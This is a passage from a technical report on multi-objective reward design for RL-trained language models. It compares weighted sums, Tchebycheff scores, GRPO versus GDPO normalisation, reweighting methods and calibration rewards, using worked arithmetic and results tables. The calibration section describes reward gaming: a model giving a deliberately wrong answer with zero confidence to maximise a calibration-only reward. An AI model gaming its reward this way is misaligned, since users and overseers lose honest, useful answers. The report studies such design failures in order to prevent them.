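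λ would have to be above 0.40 for the paced model to earn more reward than the accurate one, or above roughly 0.57 if the accurate model typically answered after 23 seconds, as one of Singh's other accurate models did. Yet the switch to the paced model had already happened at 0.30. At that weight, training stopped at a policy that earns less reward than another policy the same starting model reached in the same number of steps.

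Other runs also earned less under their own reward than a different model would have. The model trained at λ = 0.10 earned at most 0.44, again assuming no timing credit for unanswered puzzles, while the λ = 0.15 model would have earned at least 0.52 under the same reward. The two Gaussian runs that kept their pacing earned at most 0.47 and 0.51 under their own rewards. The correctness-only model would have earned at least 0.55 under either of those rewards, although it trained for longer and with a different prompt.

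The calculation again assumes that Singh's accuracy figures count all 498 test puzzles. If they count only answered puzzles, the λ = 0.15 model solved 29% of the whole set and would earn no more than 0.46 under the λ = 0.30 reward. In that case, the paced model might have been better.

The λ = 0.30 run fell short of the best policy, since at least one better policy exists, but this was a single run and others at that weight might end differently. The Gaussian run with σ = 0.17 also gave timing a weight of 0.30 and ended up among the accurate models, which suggests that the weight alone does not determine the outcome.

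A dip in the reward between the two policies would explain why training stopped. The table adds two more stopping times, with invented accuracies, to the ten-second example and shows their scores at λ = 0.30.

| Stop at | Accuracy | Timing score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 13 s | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| 16 s | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| 23 s | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

If a model usually stops at 10 seconds and occasionally runs to 13 or 16, the longer attempts get a lower reward, so GRPO makes them less likely. The model would have to sample attempts of around 23 seconds to find the higher reward. This would be an example of the stalling that Lu and Jiang describe. Singh did not publish the figures needed to check for this dip in reward, and 200 training steps may also have been too few.

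If this explanation is right, there may be a middle result that training won't reach at any value of λ, because each weight leads to one stopping place or another. A developer could still get a result between Singh's two groups of models by sending half the puzzles to the λ = 0.30 model and half to the λ = 0.15 model. Accuracy would be about 0.34. The correlation between answer time and budget would be roughly 0.5 if the accurate model's times were spread like those of the σ = 0.17 run, where half the times fell between 15 and 32 seconds. This would be a middle result on both of Singh's measures, but it would not give users more answers that are both correct and on time than the two models already produce.

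### Scores that reward balance

A designer who wants a compromise in a hollow can use a formula other than a weighted sum. The best-known alternative is Tchebycheff scalarisation. It starts from an ideal point p, usually the best value available on each objective, and penalises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

score = −max over i of (wᵢ × |pᵢ − Vᵢ|)

Here Vᵢ is the policy's average on objective i and wᵢ is that objective's weight. The full formula also subtracts a tiny multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls, so improving any objective always raises its value.

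In the example with the inward curve, the ideal is an accuracy of 0.50 and a timing score of 1. With weights of 0.6 on accuracy and 0.4 on timing, the middle option ranks first.

| Stop at | Accuracy shortfall × 0.6 | Timing shortfall × 0.4 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 15 s | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 23 s | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Perny and Weng that every policy on the Pareto front is best for some choice of Tchebycheff weights. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024), a theoretical paper, compares three ways of setting the target for multi-objective reinforcement learning and favors the Tchebycheff method over the weighted sum.

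Standard algorithms may stop working with a non-linear score, because they add up rewards step by step, and a non-linear score of a total is not the total of the scores. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the score is the smaller of two totals. Suppose an agent can finish by collecting either (4, 4) or (0, 5). If it already has (3, 3), it should take (4, 4) and finish with a score of 7. If it already has (5, 0), it should take (0, 5), which gives (5, 5) and a score of 5, because (4, 4) would give (9, 4) and a score of 4. The best action depends on what the agent has already earned, which standard algorithms don't take into account.

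A language model that receives one reward per answer avoids this problem, because there are no rewards to add up within the answer. The designer still has to decide whether to apply the formula to each answer or to the averages over many answers. Hayes and colleagues illustrate this choice with two commuters. One has a flexible employer and can be late on some days as long as the average is good. The other pays a fine for every late arrival, so each journey has to be on time.

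The two approaches can rank models very differently. Suppose half of model A's answers are correct but late, and the other half are wrong but on time. Half of model B's answers are correct and on time, and the rest are wrong and late. Both models are 50% accurate and 50% punctual, so any formula that uses only these averages gives them the same score. The hard gate from *Engagement Process* scores each answer separately, so it gives A 0 and B 0.5.

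A better formula doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. Lu and Jiang compared ten methods, including a smoothed version of Tchebycheff scalarisation, which also lost accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base it improved all three objectives, and only the plain weighted sum caused interference. Other methods in the comparison adjust the weights during training or turn an objective into a constraint.

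### Choosing after seeing the options

A designer who fixes the weights before training has to guess what each weight will produce. Roijers and colleagues point out that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives. Hayes and colleagues add that the wrong people often make this guess. An engineer who sets the weights for a reservoir controller is deciding how much flood risk to accept for a better harvest, a decision that belongs to the government or the people affected.

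Both surveys recommend a "utility-based approach", in which the designer first establishes what is known about the user's preferences and whether a randomised policy is acceptable, then decides what the algorithm has to find. If the preferences are a weighted sum with unknown weights, the corners of the achievable set are enough. The corners are also enough for other preferences if randomising is acceptable, because mixing them gives the rest of the front. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer needs the whole Pareto front only when the preferences are unknown and possibly non-linear and the policy must be deterministic.

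They illustrate the benefit with a public transport system that has to balance delays against pollution. The operator pays for pollution with credits whose price changes daily, and planning the whole network again every day would take too long. Instead, it can compute in advance a set of plans that includes a best one for every possible price, then look up the right one each morning.

The simplest way to build such a set is to train repeatedly with different weights. Hayes and colleagues describe two improvements. Each run can start from what earlier runs learned, and an adaptive search can choose the next weights so that it doesn't keep finding the same policy. Another approach gives the weights to the policy as an input, so the user can change them without retraining. Multi-Objective Fitted Q-Iteration, for example, learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and produces approximate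 values for all weightings in one training process.

Training a large language model repeatedly takes a lot of compute. The pacing experiment also shows that a run can stop short of the best policy for its reward weights, so the finished set may contain poor policies and omit good ones.

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, propose a method called PRISM that postpones the choice of weights in a different way. It trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that captures answers failing on any of them. All of these share a single language model, and a short learned prefix switches it from one policy to another. At each token, the method combines their logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities:

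combined logit = Σ αₖ × (logit of positive policy k) − γ × (logit of negative policy)

The weights α, minus γ, must add up to 1. The user can change them after training.

Adding logits multiplies the policies' probabilities, so it favours answers that are likely under several policies. Suppose one policy gives quick wrong answers 75% of the time, slow correct answers 5% of the time and quick correct answers 20% of the time, and a second policy has the first two figures swapped. Choosing between the policies with a fair coin toss still gives 20% quick correct answers, whereas multiplying their probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling gives 34%. PRISM combines policies token by token, so this calculation only approximates its effect on whole answers.

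Liang and colleagues tested the method on science questions, with one reward for correct answers and one for the required format. The table shows the percentage of answers to GPQA questions that met both requirements. GDPO is a variant of GRPO that normalises each reward separately.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, rewards added | GDPO | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 28.4 |
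| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 10.5 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 16.5 | 27.5 | 26.8 | 28.6 |

The gain is large for the first model, which never used the required format before training, and small for the last. Liang and colleagues report an overall lead of 8.0 points over the best alternative on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but one of the averages used to calculate that lead doesn't match its components. Recalculating the average reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

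With PRISM, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GPQA still fell from 33.9% to 31.9%, though training on the sum of the rewards lowered it further, to 29.9%. PRISM also runs the model once per policy for every token. Two rewards require three runs, which can happen in parallel but still take about three times the computation. Correctness and format compete much less than correctness and speed do on a search puzzle, so these results are weak evidence about whether PRISM could preserve pacing.

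### Can a single reward express the goal?

The dispute over whether a single reward is enough underlies the choice of formula. *Reward Is Enough* (Silver et al., 2021) argued that maximising a reward in a rich environment could be enough to produce abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence. *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew et al., 2022) replied that some aspects of intelligence require several separate rewards, and that a powerful system trained on a single one would carry unacceptable risks of unsafe or unethical behaviour.

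The two papers partly address different questions. A single reward might be enough to make a system capable and still be a poor way to tell it what people value. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues in 2023, made the second question precise by working out which preferences a single reward can represent. The preferences must rank any two prospects, contain no cycles, and include no outcome so good or bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. They must also treat time consistently and satisfy independence, which means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

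Some reasonable preferences violate the independence condition. A designer might prefer a half-and-half mixture of the quick and slow policies to either one alone, for example because it treats two groups of users more evenly. Any single reward gives the mixture the average of the two policies' rewards, which can't be higher than both. Supporters of a single reward can respond that the designer has described the outcomes too coarsely and should reward fairness between the groups directly. This can work, but the reward then has to depend on what many users received, not just on one answer.

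A single reward can state the goal of the pacing task if a user judges each answer separately and wants it to be correct by the deadline. The hard gate is such a reward, so a failure to reach the goal would come from the training. A requirement such as "at least 90% of answers on time, and as many correct as possible" is harder to express because it concerns the average over many answers. With a weighted sum, the designer would have to find a weight that happens to produce 90%, and on a straight edge a small change in the weight can move the best policy from well below 90% to well above it.

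## How can the learning algorithm itself mute a reward term?

The learning algorithm rescales rewards before using them, so a term's influence on training depends on more than its weight in the reward formula. For each group of rollouts, GRPO adds the terms together and divides by the spread of the total. A term therefore has little effect in a group where another term varies much more, and no effect in a group where every rollout earns the same amount from it.

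*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, Nvidia, January 2026) describes one form of this problem and proposes a variant of GRPO to correct it. Its mathematics experiments also show the reverse of the pacing case. Models rewarded for both correct and short answers quickly learned to give short ones, and lost accuracy on the hardest problems.

### The same advantage for one success and for two

Suppose a group has two rollouts, each scored on two rewards worth 0 or 1, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. The first rollout earns neither reward. The totals are 0 and 1 if the second rollout earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both.

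With totals of 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71. Each total lies 0.5 from the mean, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. With totals of 0 and 2, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.41, and each total lies 1 from the mean. The advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. (Liu and colleagues divide by the number of rollouts minus one when they calculate the standard deviation. The version in this report's earlier examples would give ±1 in both cases.)

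The second reward doubled the gap between the rollouts, but it also doubled the spread, so dividing by the spread cancelled the increase. GRPO therefore rewards satisfying both requirements no more than satisfying one. It reduces the six possible pairs of totals for two rollouts to two results, ±0.71 if the totals differ and 0 if they are equal.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps. It first calculates a separate advantage for each reward k within the group:

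Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ) / standard deviation of rₖ

It then adds these advantages, multiplied by any weights the designer has chosen:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

| Totals | GRPO | GDPO, first reward | GDPO, second reward | GDPO, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | 0 | ±0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±0.71 | ±1.41 |

Finally, GDPO normalises the sums over the whole batch, which contains the groups for many different questions:

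final advantage = (A − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation + a tiny constant)

If the batch held only the two groups in the table, the batch standard deviation would be 1.29 and the final advantages would be ±0.55 and ±1.10. Every sum is divided by the same number, so the second group's advantages are still twice as large as the first's. This step keeps the advantages from growing as the designer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, some runs failed to converge.

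GDPO can lose differences between rollouts. Suppose three rollouts earn 1, 1 and 0 on the first reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO gives non-zero advantages. It does so for each reward separately, with 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. With equal weights, however, the two advantages for each rollout add up to zero.

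The new order of steps also changes how a weight affects training. Under GRPO, a term's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation, whereas GDPO removes the effect of the standard deviation. In the earlier example of a model that stops at either 10 or 23 seconds, half the time each, correctness has a standard deviation of 0.47 and the timing score one of 0.28. A timing weight of 0.30 under GDPO therefore has the same relative effect as a weight of about 0.50 under GRPO. The weight at which training stops favouring lateness falls from 0.62 to 0.37, so GDPO would make punctuality easier to protect in this example, but a weight of 0.30 would still be too small. Singh trained his models with GRPO, so nobody knows whether GDPO would have changed his results.

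### Tool calling

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its arguments. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four rollouts per question, and repeated each run five times. The table shows average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

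| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures, though only slightly with the larger model. Some newer versions of GRPO omit the division by the standard deviation. This separates the two cases in the first example, giving ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. But the model trained this way never learned the format (0% in the third row), although it learned correctness about as well as the others.

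The difference in scale between the rewards is a likely reason. If all the calls in a group are equally correct but only half have the right format, the advantages before dividing by the standard deviation are ±0.5. If half the calls earn 3 for correctness and half earn −3, the advantages are ±3. Groups whose calls differ in correctness therefore dominate the update. Dividing by the standard deviation brings the advantages in both groups to about ±1.

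This failure also casts doubt on part of Liu and colleagues' explanation for GDPO's success. They emphasise that GDPO produces more distinct advantage values than GRPO. The version without division also does this, but it did worse. Putting the two rewards on an equal scale probably mattered more.

### When short answers were easier than correct ones

In the mathematics experiment, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens, so an answer could exceed the 4,000-token limit and still be correct.

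With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO and GDPO both raised the length reward almost to its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped over the same period. Correctness then recovered, more under GDPO than under GRPO. After about 400 steps, correctness under GRPO began to fall again. The longest answers in each batch also grew sharply, although the average length reward stayed nearly perfect.

The table shows results on AIME 2024, the hardest of the five test sets.

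| Model | Training | Accuracy | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| | GRPO | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| | GDPO | 29.4% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | None | 63.7% | 71.3% |
| | GRPO | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| | GDPO | 56.9% | 0.1% |

All six trained models were 0.4 to 9.1 percentage points less accurate on AIME than their starting models. On the easier test sets, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The loss was therefore concentrated on problems for which the starting models usually wrote more than 4,000 tokens.

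Some of this loss may come from keeping answers short, which a designer might accept. But for each of the three models, GDPO was more accurate on AIME than GRPO and exceeded the length limit less often, so GRPO had room to improve on both. The evidence for the size of the accuracy gap is weak. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gap, 6.3 points, is about two problems, and Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool calling.

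In Singh's correctness-only run, the model lost its timing because the reward didn't include it. Here the reward weighted both properties equally, and the easier one dominated. A model can shorten an answer just by stopping sooner, but it has to reason better to become more accurate. A minor objective that is easy to satisfy can therefore crowd out the main one, although designers usually worry about the reverse.

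### Why a lower weight changed so little

The obvious response is to reduce the weight on length. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Each cell shows AIME accuracy, then the share of answers over the length limit.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% |
| 0.50 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% |
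| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% |

At half the original weight, both methods still kept at least about 98% of answers within the limit. The over-length rate clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25, and even then AIME accuracy stayed below the untrained model's 55.4%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to maximise a much easier reward first, whatever the weights.

GRPO can also cancel the weight on a reward term when it computes advantages. Suppose the model fails a hard problem in all 16 attempts, and eight of the attempts are within the length limit. All 16 get the same correctness reward, so only the length reward differs. With a length weight of w, the short attempts earn w and the long ones earn 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both w/2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the short attempts an advantage of +1 and the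 long ones −1, for any positive w. On problems that the model can't yet solve, the weight therefore cancels out, and GRPO trains the model to give shorter wrong answers.

GDPO applies the weight after normalising, so the weight does not cancel. But in such a group no correctness signal opposes the length term, so a lower weight may only slow the shortening, and 500 steps can still be enough to complete it.

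### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on correctness. A short correct answer earned 2, a long correct answer 1, and a wrong answer 0 at any length. This penalizes length less than the hard budget gate in *Engagement Process*, which gave no reward to correct answers over the budget. When all 16 attempts are wrong, they now earn the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model to shorten its reasoning on problems it can't solve.

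| Length weight | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.50 | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

At equal weights, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Each reduction in the weight now let more answers run long, as expected. Control was still coarse, because most of the change came between weights of 1.00 and 0.75, and further reductions made almost no difference on AIME.

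Even with the condition, the two algorithms performed differently. On average over the five test sets, GDPO with equal weights reached 70.4% accuracy, with 4.9% of its answers over the length limit. GRPO matched that accuracy when the length weight was lowered to 0.50, but 17.1% of its answers were then over the limit.

A programming experiment added a third reward, for code that runs without errors. With only the pass-rate and conditional length rewards, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. Adding the third reward lowered GDPO's error rate on every benchmark, but it also lowered its pass rate, with the largest drop on TACO, from 48.4% to 45.1%. GRPO's pass rate rose on three of the four benchmarks after the same change, and the two algorithms finished about level. Separate normalisation gives each new term its full influence on training, which can reduce performance on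 the term the designer cares about most.

### Other ways a term goes quiet

A yes-or-no reward gives no learning signal when all the rollouts in a group pass or all of them fail. This can hold back a property the model rarely shows. The untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B used the correct tool-calling format 4.7% of the time. If that rate were the same on every question, about 82% of groups of four would contain no correctly formatted answer, and so no signal on format. The signal also fades as a model improves. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, 2026) found in a tool-calling experiment that correctness varied within 61% of groups in the first ten steps, but within only about 10% later.

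Once a property has become reliable, GDPO penalizes an occasional failure heavily. If 15 of 16 rollouts are on time, the late one gets a timing advantage of about −3.9. Under GRPO with equal weights, its lateness would contribute only about −1.7 to its advantage if half the answers were correct and correctness were unrelated to timing.

Whether this reaction helps depends on how the reward measures the property. A missed deadline is a real failure, so a designer who wants to preserve punctuality should welcome a strong response, but a small dip in a fine-grained quality score may be noise. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAW* that such noise misleads both algorithms. In an example adapted from theirs, one of four rollouts makes progress on a term the model is still learning, which earns it +1.73. On a term the model has mastered, that rollout happens to score 0.05 below average and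 another happens to score 0.05 above. GDPO turns these differences into −1.41 and +1.41. The rollout that made progress ends with an advantage of 0.32, while the one that was only lucky ends with 0.84.

GRPO does not inflate small differences in this way, but it can let random variation in one term cancel a small improvement in another. If a term has only begun to rise, from 0 to 0.04 in one rollout, a random dip of 0.03 in a term the model has already mastered is enough to cancel that rollout's lead over the group's average.

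Multiplying the reward terms mutes one of them by design. Under Singh's multiplicative reward, wrong answers carried no timing signal, and about 85% of the untrained model's answers were wrong. The conditional length reward also leaves wrong answers without a timing signal, so, like the difficulty-aware penalties, it is too lenient for a user with a fixed deadline.

Some comparisons by Liang and colleagues suggest that multiplying rewards instead of adding them can help or hurt. On GPQA science questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct used the required format 77% of the time after training on the sum of the rewards, but only 38% after training on the product, hardly more than before training. In tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the format was correct 88% of the time with the product and 64% with the sum. Multiplying removes the reward for good format on a wrong answer, which weakens the incentive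 to use the format, but it also removes the reward for a correct answer in the wrong format, which strengthens that incentive.

### Giving less weight to what the model has mastered

Several methods published later in 2026 start from GDPO and change how much each reward counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiply each reward's weight by

(1 − s)^γ

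where s is how far the average reward has risen from its minimum towards its maximum, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the length reward is at 95% of its range and correctness at 40%, γ = 0.75 makes correctness count 6.4 times as much relative to length as it did before. The adjustment can turn a reward into a penalty. With these figures, a rollout with +1 on length and −0.8 on correctness has a positive total under GDPO, but the total becomes negative for any γ above about 0.09.

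In a first set of mathematics experiments with one run per setting, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. It also produced more over-length answers in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7%. In programming, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks, usually with more programs that crashed or failed to compile.

A comparison on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used two or three training runs for each method. The length reward started to fall at 1,024 tokens and reached zero at 2,048. Accuracy is averaged across four mathematics test sets and is reported with the standard deviation between runs.

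| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% ± 0.7 | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| Saturation-aware, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

GDPO finished more than five points below the untrained model, the clearest published sign that separate normalisation is not enough when one reward is easy to earn. GDPO's answers were also by far the shortest in the table, so part of the gap reflects a different balance between accuracy and length. The two reweighting methods produced answers about as long as GRPO's and were far more accurate. With so few runs, the 2.5-point lead over SAW could be chance. Two other new methods, DVAO and GD²PO, scored 40.0% and 39.5% in Wang and colleagues' own re-runs.

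The untrained model's average may be too high because it includes a score of 50% on AIME with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Liu and colleagues found that what appears to be the same model exceeded 4,000 tokens on 86% of its AIME answers. If so, it could hardly finish half the problems within the limit. If its true AIME score under the limit were 15%, the average would be 39.0%, and GDPO would have improved on it.

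The saturation rule can also fail to protect a property the model already has. Such a property starts with a high s, so the rule gives it little weight until the model has begun to lose it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the model keeps what it has learned.

SAW, the method that He and colleagues propose, measures how informative each reward is by its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For a yes-or-no reward with success rate p, this is √((1 − p)/p), which is 2 at a success rate of 20% and 0.23 at 95%. SAW weights each reward in proportion to this value, so if two rewards had these success rates, the harder one would get about 90% of the total weight. In their tool-calling runs, the model mastered correctness after 25 to 30 steps and only then improved on format, and SAW sped up that second phase. This reversed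 the order in the mathematics experiment, where the model learned the formal requirement first. Which reward is easier depends on the task and on the reward's scale, so a designer can't assume that the model will always learn the main objective more slowly.

SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step, but the gains were small. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% under GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% under GDPO. With the 3B model, GDPO alone reached 35.6%, below GRPO's 36.3%, and adding SAW raised it to 36.6%. He and colleagues averaged four evaluations, which does not show how much results would vary between training runs. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score under GDPO from 18.8 to 19.1 out of 20, but the same language model did the scoring in both training and testing, so some of that gain may reflect its biases.

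Zhai and colleagues later tested SAW on writing database queries, with several training runs per method. Adding SAW to GDPO lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% with a 3B model but raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% with a 7B model, so reweighting by variation does not reliably improve accuracy.

### Sending each reward to the right tokens

GRPO and GDPO give every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when a tool call has perfect arguments but is missing one format tag, the format penalty applies to the arguments too. MRTPO, a method from Zhai and colleagues, estimates which tokens each reward depends on. It runs the finished answer through the model twice, once with the information the checker uses, such as the required format, and once without it. It treats the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most as the most relevant. It then distributes half of each reward's advantage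 in proportion to relevance and the other half evenly. A token with four times the average relevance gets 2.5 times the usual advantage, and an irrelevant one gets half.

The method's main benefit in tool calling was faster learning. After ten training steps, the 1.5B model used the correct format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% under GDPO and 4% under GRPO. By the end of training, its accuracy was at most 1.6 points above GDPO's. The method helped more with database queries, by 1.3 and 1.6 points, and with instructions with five to thirteen separate requirements, where one test improved by 2.4 and 3.2 points. Shuffling the relevance weights within each answer eliminated the gain on queries, which is good evidence that the placement of the advantage caused it. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

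MRTPO can't do the same for response length, because no particular token makes an answer too long. Zhai and colleagues recommend spreading such rewards evenly across tokens, as GDPO does. MRTPO therefore doesn't directly help with pacing, which depends on how many tokens the model writes.

### Separate policies instead of separate advantages

PRISM avoids adding up advantages by training a policy for each reward and combining the policies when the model generates text. Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on tool calling with a correctness reward alone, then added a format reward and finally a length reward. As they added rewards, correctness fell clearly under GDPO and under the product of rewards. It stayed fairly stable under the plain sum, but that model learned format and length poorly. Under PRISM, correctness stayed nearly the same.

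On helpfulness and safety, which reward models score continuously, GDPO did no better than the plain sum. On one test set, GDPO averaged 3.20, the plain sum 3.26, and PRISM 3.41. On two others, GDPO and the plain sum scored practically the same. PRISM and GDPO were close in overall tool-calling accuracy, and each was ahead under one of the two methods of judging the calls.

These comparisons may understate what GDPO can do. In the formula Liang and colleagues give for GDPO, the final normalisation covers the rollouts for a single question rather than the whole batch. In the two-rollout example, that formula would shrink ±1.41 back to ±0.71 and restore the problem GDPO was meant to solve. If their code follows the formula, they compared PRISM with a weaker algorithm than the one Nvidia published.

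## Which other properties have been lost to a stronger reward?

Developers have reported similar losses in at least four other properties: stating confidence honestly, being frank with users, reasoning in the user's language, and following instructions about the form of an answer. Fixing these losses affected performance to widely varying degrees. Teaching one model to state its confidence honestly barely reduced its accuracy, while keeping another model's reasoning in Ukrainian erased most of its gains on hard problems.

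### Confidence that matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a mistake, so guessing never earns less than admitting uncertainty.

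Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and trained it with

R = c − (q − c)²

They subtract the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong answer with the same confidence earns −0.81.

Rewarding calibration can backfire, because a model can make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The correctness term removes the incentive to do this. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its average reward is

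p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The best confidence to state is therefore q = p, which gives an average reward of p². That reward rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct. The table shows the average reward for honestly stated confidence under three designs. The last column replaces the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another common measure of forecasting error.

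| Chance of being correct | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a deliberately wrong answer earns a higher reward than any honest answer the model is unsure of. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, had this flaw. The logarithmic score brings the flaw back for answers with a 50% chance of being correct, because its penalties have no upper limit. The flaw would also return if the Brier score counted double, because the average reward would be negative for answers with any chance of being correct between 0% and 50%.

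The combined reward does change how much the model gains from becoming more accurate, and it gives less for progress on hard questions. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03, compared with 0.10 under R = c, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained other copies on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

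| Test | Reward in training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other datasets (after HotpotQA training) | Untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 |
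| | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| | Correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 |

Training on correctness alone worsened calibration only on the unfamiliar datasets, where the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA the error fell to 0.37, but this improvement is misleading. Both errors equal the trained model's share of wrong answers, exactly as they would if it had assigned 100% confidence to every answer. By the same calculation, the untrained model's stated confidence averaged about 93%. The error on HotpotQA fell because the trained model gave more correct answers, while its confidence became even less realistic.

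The untrained model, however, had little calibration to lose. When a correct and a wrong HotpotQA answer were picked at random, the model had stated higher confidence in the correct one about 54% of the time, barely better than chance. That figure was 50% after training on correctness alone and 69% after training with the combined reward, so the combined reward did more to teach calibration than to preserve it. Damani and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which well-calibrated models became overconfident after reinforcement learning.

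During the correctness-only training, the model did not state any confidence, so confidence could not have affected the reward for any rollout. The covariance between confidence and reward therefore can't explain the change. The change probably came from the shared parameters, which the training altered for other reasons.

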